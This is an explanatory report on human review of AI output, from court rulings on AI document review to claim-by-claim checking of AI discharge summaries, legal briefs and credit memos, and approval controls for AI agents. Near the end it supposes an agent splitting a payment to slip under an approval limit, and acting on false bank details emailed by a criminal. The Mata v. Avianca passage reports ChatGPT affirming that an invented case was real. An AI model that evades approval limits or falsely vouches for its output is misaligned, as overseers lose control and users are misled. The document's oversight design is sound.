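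The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from using search strings before the AI review and to make it run the AI on the complete files of all 19 chosen employees. They also asked for LinkedIn's error and elusion figures. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all these requests in an order signed on 30 June and filed on 1 July.

Beeler noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that any search string was too narrow. Two employees' files alone held about 800 gigabytes, so reviewing everything would have been expensive. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and said the plaintiffs could return to court if the sides did not agree.

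Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains her two independent reasons for refusing to order disclosure of the error and elusion figures. LinkedIn had already disclosed everything the protocol required, and the plaintiffs had not shown the "specific deficiency" that courts require for this kind of "discovery on discovery". eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her order as saying that "mere speculation" is not enough.

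DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness determinations. That description is fair only in a narrow sense, because the plaintiffs never challenged this use of AI, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was acceptable. The New York Law Journal points out that she did not say she was approving it. Her order does not bind other courts.

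ComplexDiscovery identifies the main difficulty with the result, which is that only LinkedIn can sample the documents its AI rejected. The plaintiffs need the elusion figures to find a deficiency, but they can't get those figures until they find one. They have other ways to look. For example, the lawsuit concerns LinkedIn's agreements with potential rivals, which should have their own copies of emails with LinkedIn. If LinkedIn failed to produce several of those emails, the plaintiffs would have a specific deficiency to show the judge.

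### The sample that Uber had to produce

On 2 July, another magistrate judge in the same district ordered more disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is suing Uber over its paid subscription service and suspected that Uber's reviewers were marking too few documents responsive. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished, so the FTC expected only 72,000 in total. Uber replied that its estimate left out Slack messages and the total would be around 156,000.

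Only 10% of the documents that Uber reviewed were responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC attributed it to narrow coding. Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that "there is no real way to answer that question without data." He ordered Uber to produce 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive when they first trained its classifier, excluding privileged ones.

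A sample that small can be informative. Suppose the FTC finds that 15 of the 300 documents (5%) are responsive. If the same rate applies to everything the reviewers rejected, then for every 100 documents, they marked 10 responsive and missed 4.5 among the 90 they rejected. Even if all 10 were correct, recall would be only 69% (10 of 14.5).

Uber argued that the training documents were work product. Judge Hixson replied that if coding a document made it work product, the responsive documents would be protected too, and no party would ever have to produce any documents. But he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because Uber's production deadline was 11 days away.

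Paul Hastings contrasts the two orders and expects that courts may keep disagreeing when the parties have no protocol. The facts also differed, because the FTC disputed particular coding decisions and asked for documents, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for performance figures that their own protocol did not require. LinkedIn also had no training set to sample. The closest equivalent would be the documents its staff checked for quality control, and a future plaintiff might do better by asking for some of those.

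It also matters when the rules for validating a review are set. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that on 10 July, federal judge John D. Bates in Washington, D.C., settled a dispute over a discovery protocol before the review had begun. He required the producing party to establish a validation process and allowed technology-assisted review (TAR) only under a protocol agreed in advance. Without validation, he wrote, "discovery would be a black box". The parties in James v. Cerebras Systems had avoided this kind of dispute by agreeing to share their test results.

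### Hospital peer review and bank examinations

Hospitals and banks keep some reviews confidential by law, even when the other side in a lawsuit wants them.

| | Hospital peer review | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | A committee's evaluation of a clinician's care | A regulator's examination reports and related communications |
| Who controls the protection | Usually the hospital or its committee | The regulator |
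| What outsiders may still obtain | The patient's original medical record | The bank's own business records |
| Main limits | Varies by state; federal courts often decline to apply it to federal claims | A court can order disclosure if the need is strong enough |

If the stroke patient sued, the hospital would normally have to produce Malik's two entries, because they belong to the medical record. In many states, it could withhold a committee's later discussion of whether Malik should have read the scan sooner. A 2005 federal law also protects certain safety analyses that hospitals prepare for organisations that collect and study them. Florida is more open, because its voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

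If an examiner criticises a bank's validation of a loan model, the bank generally cannot publish the criticism without the regulator's permission, even to defend itself. But the validation report itself is usually the bank's own business record, so an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it. A validator should therefore not assume that a candid finding will stay private just because an examiner has read it.

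### Candour and outside scrutiny

Supporters of confidentiality argue that people write more honest reviews when their opponents will not read them. A radiologist on a hospital committee might write "I would have opened this scan immediately" in a confidential review, but only "delay noted" in one that the patient's lawyer could obtain.

The FDA used to leave manufacturers' internal audits out of routine inspections for this reason, according to *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*, by the consultancy Global Key Solutions. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a Johnson & Johnson lawyer told a conference in May that staff were being "more careful" with the language of audits, so that the context was accurate. Another lawyer thought it was too early to judge the effect. More careful wording could mean vaguer criticism or fewer careless accusations,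 so this is only weak evidence that openness reduces candour.

The FDA answers in its *Quality Management System Regulation* that manufacturers already give these documents to other regulators. An agency official also told the conference that inspectors need a reason to open them, such as evidence of poor risk management. This resembles the requirement in Schulte to show a specific deficiency, but an FDA inspector can find that evidence in the manufacturer's other records, whereas the LinkedIn plaintiffs could see only what LinkedIn chose to produce.

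Outsiders have a better chance of checking a privilege review than a responsiveness review, because they at least get a log of the documents the other side withheld as privileged. No similar log exists for documents that a party has marked not responsive. In July, a federal judge found "serious questions" about Amazon's privilege review and let the FTC seek a new one (Wilts, 2026, *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says*).

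The need for candour is a strong reason to keep written opinions confidential but a weak reason to withhold the figures in Schulte, because an elusion rate contains no frank criticism of a colleague. A better argument against forced disclosure is that it leads to expensive disputes about the review instead of the lawsuit. It might also discourage testing, since a party that never measures its elusion rate has no bad result to disclose. Judges can reduce both problems by deciding before the review starts which test a party will run and which figures it will share, while keeping reviewers' comments confidential.

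To encourage honest testing, lending law also lets lenders keep the results of certain self-tests for discrimination privileged. The privilege applies only if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when a test shows a likely violation. The lender must also keep the results and a record of any correction for 25 months. The privilege does not cover the loan files, so a refused applicant's lawyer can still look for discrimination there.

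## Building a review form for generative AI output

Stroke software either raises an alert or doesn't, so a radiologist can record a review of it in a few fields. A language model's summary of a hospital stay contains many statements, and one can be dangerous while the rest are fine. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that split a one-paragraph AI summary into 30 claims and compared each with the patient's record. The software found support for 27 claims. One of the other three gave the wrong reason for putting the patient on a ventilator.

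### What changes when the output is text

An omission is harder to find than a false claim because there is no sentence to check. An expert quoted by The Hospitalist adds that the rest of the note still reads coherently. The same prompt can also produce different text each time, so a reviewer's marks apply only to the draft they saw.

Finding out which model wrote a draft can be difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a consultation, and had no version number for any of them. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, evaluated a tool at a Dutch hospital. The tool's vendor chose the model and kept the exact prompt secret. A hospital in this position can record the date of each draft and rerun a fixed set of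 old cases every week, which may reveal changes the vendor did not announce.

Parts of the older forms still work for text:

| Precedent | What survives | What must change | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device file | Intended use, users, known limits | The version field needs the model, the prompt and the date | One accuracy test that stands until the next submission |
| Override record | Output on screen, user, time | Reviewers mark each claim, including those they accept | A single choice between "accept" and "override" |
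| Document coding | Blind second review, escalation | The codes apply to claims instead of whole documents | Recall, unless someone first lists the facts that should be there |
| Privilege log | Descriptions that others can contest | The list covers missing facts as well as withheld text | Relying on an opponent to find the gaps |
| Bank validation report | Findings with a severity, an owner and a deadline | Expert checks replace the comparison with actual defaults | A yearly review of a model that may last two months |

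### A discharge summary with twelve claims

In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries for patients' family doctors. The patient is a 68-year-old woman whom the hospital treated for a blood clot in the lung and for pneumonia. The top of the completed form looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Draft summary for the family doctor; a hospital doctor must approve it |
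| Model version and prompt | Model 5.1, hospital prompt 14, 13 November 2026, 09:10; original draft saved |
| Sources supplied | Doctors' and nurses' notes from 3 to 13 November; no drug chart or allergy list |
| Claims | 11 supported, 1 contradicted, none unsupported |
| Omissions | Penicillin allergy |
| Severity | High for both errors |
| Action taken | Corrected the dose, added the allergy, rechecked both |
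| Reviewer and time | Dr R. Osei, 13 November 2026, 09:20 to 09:41 |

Osei's marks for the individual claims go underneath:

| Claim in the draft | What Osei found in the record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She came in on 3 November with chest pain | Admission note | Supported |
| 2. A scan showed a clot in the right lung | CT report | Supported |
| 3. She also had pneumonia | X-ray report | Supported |
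| 4. She took doxycycline for seven days | Drug chart | Supported |
| 5. Her heart scan was normal | Ultrasound report | Supported |
| 6. Her kidney function was normal | Blood test, 12 November | Supported |
| 7. She has type 2 diabetes | Problem list | Supported |
| 8. She went home on 13 November | Discharge order | Supported |
| 9. She should take apixaban 10 mg twice a day | Drug chart: 5 mg twice a day since 11 November | Contradicted |
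| 10. She should continue metformin 500 mg twice a day | Drug chart | Supported |
| 11. She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks | Note, 12 November | Supported |
| 12. She will visit the clot clinic in three months | Appointment list | Supported |

Patients with a lung clot usually take the blood thinner apixaban at 10 mg for the first week and 5 mg after that. The model used the 10 mg dose from an early note, which was twice the correct dose and could cause serious bleeding.

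A claim is "contradicted" when the record conflicts with it, and "unsupported" when the reviewer has checked the record and found nothing for or against it. Fox and colleagues found unsupported claims in notes of telephone consultations, where two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened. The two marks are easy to confuse. VeriFact labelled a claim about heart muscle disease "not supported" and one about vomiting "not addressed", although its explanation in both cases was that the record did not mention them.

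Clinicians find these marks difficult too. In the VeriFact study, three clinicians judged each claim, and they agreed 88.5% of the time on claims taken from AI-written summaries. When at least one marked a claim "not supported", agreement was only 34%, roughly what a two-to-one split produces. If the form requires the reviewer to enter the conflicting passage, as Osei did for claim 9, a second person can settle such a disagreement quickly.

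Links to the sources save time, but reviewers could have followed them and still missed the wrong dose. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A link from claim 9 would lead to a real note from 4 November with an order for 10 mg. The form should therefore require reviewers to check whether a later entry contradicts the claim, especially for medicines.

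### Finding what the draft leaves out

To find omissions, the reviewer needs a list of what the summary should contain, preferably one written before anyone reads the draft. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) proposes that clinicians define the key facts for a summary, and that several language models then vote on whether each is there. A hospital could start with a short standard list:

| Required item | In the record | In the draft |
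|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Penicillin: severe reaction in 2019 | Missing |
| Main diagnoses | Lung clot, pneumonia | Present |
| New or changed medicines | Apixaban | Present, with the wrong dose |
| Test results still to come | None | Not applicable |
| Follow-up | X-ray and clinic | Present |

The standard list should reflect what the hospital's own drafts tend to leave out. In the Dutch study, 20 of the 292 AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of those lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked part of the management plan, while only five lacked medication details.

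The prompt can also make some omissions visible. If every summary has an allergy line, a blank one is easy to notice. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, changed a prompt in several ways, including by adding an instruction to always document whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, although the other changes may have produced much of the improvement.

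However, a model may fill that line with something false. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports a case in which an AI scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy. In one of Fox and colleagues' recordings, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld aspirin during a heart attack. Osei should check the line against the allergy list even when it looks complete.

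The "sources supplied" field helps explain both errors in the example. The model received neither the drug chart nor the allergy list, so the hospital should supply them before spending weeks rewriting the prompt. Similarly, the Dutch tool received test results and vital signs only if somebody had written them in a note.

### Severity and the action taken

Osei rated both errors high because following the summary could realistically cause lasting injury or death. Asgari and colleagues' harm scale also counts how many patients an error affects, so an error that could kill several people ranks above one that could kill a single person. This count is more useful in a system review than on Osei's form, which concerns one woman. If the same prompt omits every patient's allergy list, the team responsible for it should treat the omission as a much larger problem than Osei's single entry suggests.

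The action field should record what the reviewer changed, because the size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians at the University of California, Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Osei changed one number and added a four-word line, which would be about 4% of a 124-word summary, the average length in the Dutch study. Those changes removed two errors that could have killed the patient.

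The form also needs an entry for drafts that nobody uses. In a Stanford pilot described by epocrates, doctors could use, edit or ignore the drafts. If they ignore the worst drafts and the hospital reviews only finished summaries, the model will look better than it is.

### Why a score of 4 out of 5 hides both errors

If the form had asked only for an overall score, Osei could reasonably have given 4 out of 5, because eleven of the twelve claims are correct, the text is clear and the follow-up plan is sensible. If the hospital released everything that scored at least 4, the family doctor would then have received the wrong dose and no warning about penicillin.

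Real scores have hidden similar problems. In the Dutch study, AI and physician summaries had the same median total, 14 out of 15. But both reviewers said they would not trust nine of the AI summaries, while no physician summary was rejected by both. The reviewers also did not have the full patient records, so they could have given a wrong dose full marks for correctness. For the same reason, their failure to notice any invented content is weak evidence that there was none.

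Taylor and colleagues used a form with four questions, about invented content, omissions, wrongly included content and bias. Each fault had a severity from 0 to 5, and the note's score was:

score = sum over the four questions of (1 − 0.2 × severity)

A perfect note scores 4, and a note with a single fault of the highest severity still scores 3. Physicians found a risk of serious harm in 19 of the 356 notes, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 scored 3 or more. The severity ratings contained useful information, which the hospital lost only when it added the ratings up.

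*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found the same pattern in ward round records for poisoned patients. Average harm scores were low for every group, but 3.1% of one model's records and 2% of another's had a high potential for harm, compared with 0.8% of physicians' records.

Under the release rule, the hospital may release a summary only when every claim has a mark, no contradicted or unsupported claim remains in the text, and every required item is present or does not apply. The summary's average score does not affect the decision. A reviewer who cannot judge a claim passes it to someone who can. If an error is high severity, a second person checks the correction before release. Osei's summary fails the rule at 09:20 and passes after the corrections.

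### Measured error rates in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from practice consultations. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found invented content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They also found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes left out.

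The two percentages have different denominators, so they should not be added. The doctors classed 44% of the invented sentences as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were much more common, so there were 286 major omissions and 84 major invented sentences.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note contains many sentences. If each sentence has the same independent chance of being invented, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one is:

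1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 = 0.447, or about 45%

The same calculation gives 23% for major inventions alone. The notes in the study were shorter, averaging 29 sentences, which would give 35% for inventions of any kind.

Invented sentences are probably not independent of each other, because one misreading of a conversation may produce several of them. With one prompt, 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 invented sentences. If invented sentences always came in groups of three, about 18% of 40-sentence notes would contain any. A hospital should count the affected notes directly instead of estimating their number from the rate per sentence.

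Newer studies have done this, with very different results:

| Source | What counted | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | An omission that the physician noticed | 18% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Invented content that the physician noticed | 11.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Any error with a risk of serious harm | 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Any error that survived a strict AI review | 31.3% |
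| Fox and colleagues | Any error that a lenient AI review accepted, in a sample of 115 notes | 96.5% |

In Taylor and colleagues' study, volunteer physicians judged drafts of their own notes, usually a few hours after the visit, so they may have missed things they had forgotten. Fox and colleagues used AI to search 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each possible error, and a third decided when they disagreed. The largest group of confirmed errors concerned allergies and medicines, including a paracetamol dose recorded as half what the doctor had said.

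The scribes in that study had no patient records, which a hospital would often supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record could prevent, lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The two also accepted all 13 refuted errors they saw, so the strict review may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

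*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) reports that published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of such a range can come from the reviewer. Using the same model, Fox and colleagues confirmed 9.3% of 1,295 possible errors with a strict instruction and 79% with a lenient one. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions the reviewers followed.

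Notes written by people also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per note. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers, in which the AI notes scored lower in all five standard cases. A hospital could use the claim-by-claim form on a sample of its doctors' own summaries to find out whether theirs or the AI's are better there.

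### Reviewing 1,000 summaries a day

In the VeriFact study, three clinicians judged each of 13,290 claims. The 39,870 judgements took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing a summary with twelve claims would take 29 minutes, or roughly half an hour with a quick check for omissions. Fully reviewing 1,000 summaries a day would take 500 hours, or about 71 people reviewing for seven hours each.

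A doctor who had treated the patient would be faster, since the clinicians in the study had to search the records of patients they didn't know. At six minutes per summary, the total falls to 100 hours, which is still a lot for a tool meant to save time. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, a physician says that the time doctors save on writing now goes into reviewing.

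Reviewers could instead check the riskiest summaries and a random sample of the rest, or have AI screen every summary and check only what it flags. AI screening works better for false claims than for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which AI checkers compared pairs of notes that differed by one error. Eight designs picked the worse note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

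The likely reason is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. The researchers got better results by having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 25% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes, while a cheaper version detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both did badly when part of the note still mentioned the missing fact, and the thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from real products.

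Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 summaries contain one serious error each, close to the rate Taylor and colleagues found. Thirty are false claims and 20 are omissions. The comparison below also assumes that:

- a full review takes half an hour and finds 70% of the errors;
- the riskiest 100 summaries, such as those for patients on blood thinners, contain 20 of the 50 errors;
- the AI flags half of the false claims and 37% of the omissions, and wrongly flags about 16% of sound summaries;
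- checking a flag takes five minutes, and reviewers confirm 90% of the correct ones.

| Method | Summaries people check | Hours a day | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 500 | 35 of 50 |
| Riskiest 100, and a random 45 of the rest | 145 | 73 | 15 of 50 |
| AI screening, and a random 50 without a flag | 220 | 39 | 21 of 50 |
| Riskiest 100 in full, AI screening of the rest, and a random 50 without a flag | 300 | 87 | 27 of 50 |

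The last method is probably the best choice for most hospitals, because it finds over three-quarters as many errors as a full review in less than a fifth of the time. It still misses 23 serious errors a day, so the doctor who signs each summary should check at least the medicines and allergies, even when the AI has flagged nothing. The hospital should also fix the prompt and the sources, since preventing an error takes less work than finding it.

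The 70% figure may be too high. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If reviewers found a third, a full review would catch 17 errors in 500 hours, fewer than AI screening would catch in 39 hours. A hospital can plant its own errors to find out which rate is closer to that of its reviewers.

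The random sample of unflagged summaries catches only about one error a day. Its main use is to measure what the AI misses, like an elusion test in document review. After a month, the hospital will have sampled 1,500 summaries, enough to notice if the screening gets worse.

The form needs a separate entry for the screening AI's version and instructions. In Fox and colleagues' sample of scribe notes, changing the instructions from strict to lenient raised the share of flagged notes from 28% to 97%. When rerun on the same note, the eight simple checkers gave the same verdict 93% of the time.

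### Checking citations in a legal brief

Most of the form can stay the same for a legal brief or a credit memo, the document in which a bank officer sets out the case for a loan. These fields change:

| Field | Legal brief | Credit memo |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Legal database and case file | Financial statements, tax returns and credit reports |
| Check for each claim | Does the case exist? Does it support the point? Is it still good law? | Does the figure match its source? Is the calculation right? |
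| Omissions | Decisions that go against the client | Other debts, late payments and guarantees |
| High severity | An invented case, or a real one that does not support a main argument | An error that could change the decision or the price |

A reviewer must look up each case in a legal database, because a model that invents a case may also confirm that it is real. In Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 on two lawyers and their firm. They had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and had then defended those cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

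A cited case either exists or doesn't, so the only sensible pass mark for citations is 100%. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, written for clinical decision support, also suggests that 100% of citations should be verifiable. But it allows up to 5% invented content in outputs with references, which would be far too lenient for a court filing.

Whether the case supports the point takes longer to check, because someone has to read it. Suppose the freezer manufacturer's lawyers use AI to draft an argument that the company had no duty to warn existing customers. The reviewer might record:

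| Citation | Does it exist? | Does it support the point? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Yes | Yes, on the page cited | Kept |
| Case B | Yes | No; the quotation comes from a dissenting judge | Replaced |
| Case C | No; the reference leads to a different case | Not applicable | Removed, with the argument that relied on it |

A reviewer who checks only whether the cited decisions exist would pass Case B, which could embarrass the lawyers almost as much as Case C. The reviewer should also search for decisions that the draft leaves out. Professional rules in most US states require a lawyer to tell the court about binding decisions directly against the client's position if the other side hasn't cited them.

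### Checking the figures in a credit memo

The conclusion of a credit memo can be wrong even when every figure is correct. Suppose an AI draft reports that a bakery earns $600,000 a year before debt payments and owes $400,000 a year on its loans, so its earnings cover the payments 1.5 times, above the bank's minimum of 1.25. The earnings and loan payments match the bakery's accounts, and the division is right.

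The draft leaves out $200,000 a year in equipment lease payments, which the bank counts as debt. With the lease, the bakery's debt payments total $600,000 a year, which equals its earnings. The reviewer would find this only by comparing the memo with a list of all the bakery's debts. The omission is severe because it changes the decision, and the memo cannot go to the loan committee until someone corrects the calculation.

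Credit memos also contain forecasts, such as "sales will grow by 8% next year", which no document can prove. The reviewer should mark these as assumptions and record who made them. An 8% forecast from the bakery's owner deserves less trust than a signed contract with a new customer.

### Approving what an agent does

Reviewers can correct text before it is released. An AI agent may send a payment or a prescription itself, and by the time someone reads the record, the money has gone or the patient has taken the tablets. The OCC bases its risk tiers partly on how much authority the bank transfers to the agent.

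According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), firms at Bank of England roundtables urged a shift towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, because agents make it harder to keep a person involved in each decision. This is a good argument against having people approve every step, but a weak one against having them approve the few steps that nobody can undo. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and 20 are irreversible, approving those 20 at five minutes each takes 100 minutes a day.

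In this invented example, a company's agent wants to pay a supplier whose bank details have recently changed:

| Field | Approval before the payment | Log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay $48,000 to the account ending 2210 | Paid $48,000 to the account ending 2210 |
| Evidence | Invoice and delivery note match; M. Reyes phoned the supplier on its old number | Bank confirmation |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No |
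| Person or system | M. Reyes | Payment agent, version 2.3 |
| Time | 10:14, valid for 30 minutes | 10:16 |

Reyes approves one exact payment. If the agent changes the amount or the account, the payment software should block the payment and require a new approval. The phone call is essential because a criminal could have emailed the agent false bank details, which the agent's explanation would repeat. Reyes also needs to see the original invoice, since the agent's summary might leave out the change of account.

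An agent could avoid an approval limit without anyone intending it to. If payments under $10,000 need no approval, the agent could send a supplier $48,000 in five payments of $9,600 without any approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total that each supplier receives over a set period, such as a week.

The log should include every step, with the agent's version, the information it used and any attempt the software blocked. Staff can review a random daily sample of the reversible steps and all blocked attempts. If the log shows an irreversible step without a matching approval, the company should suspend the agent until it knows how that happened.
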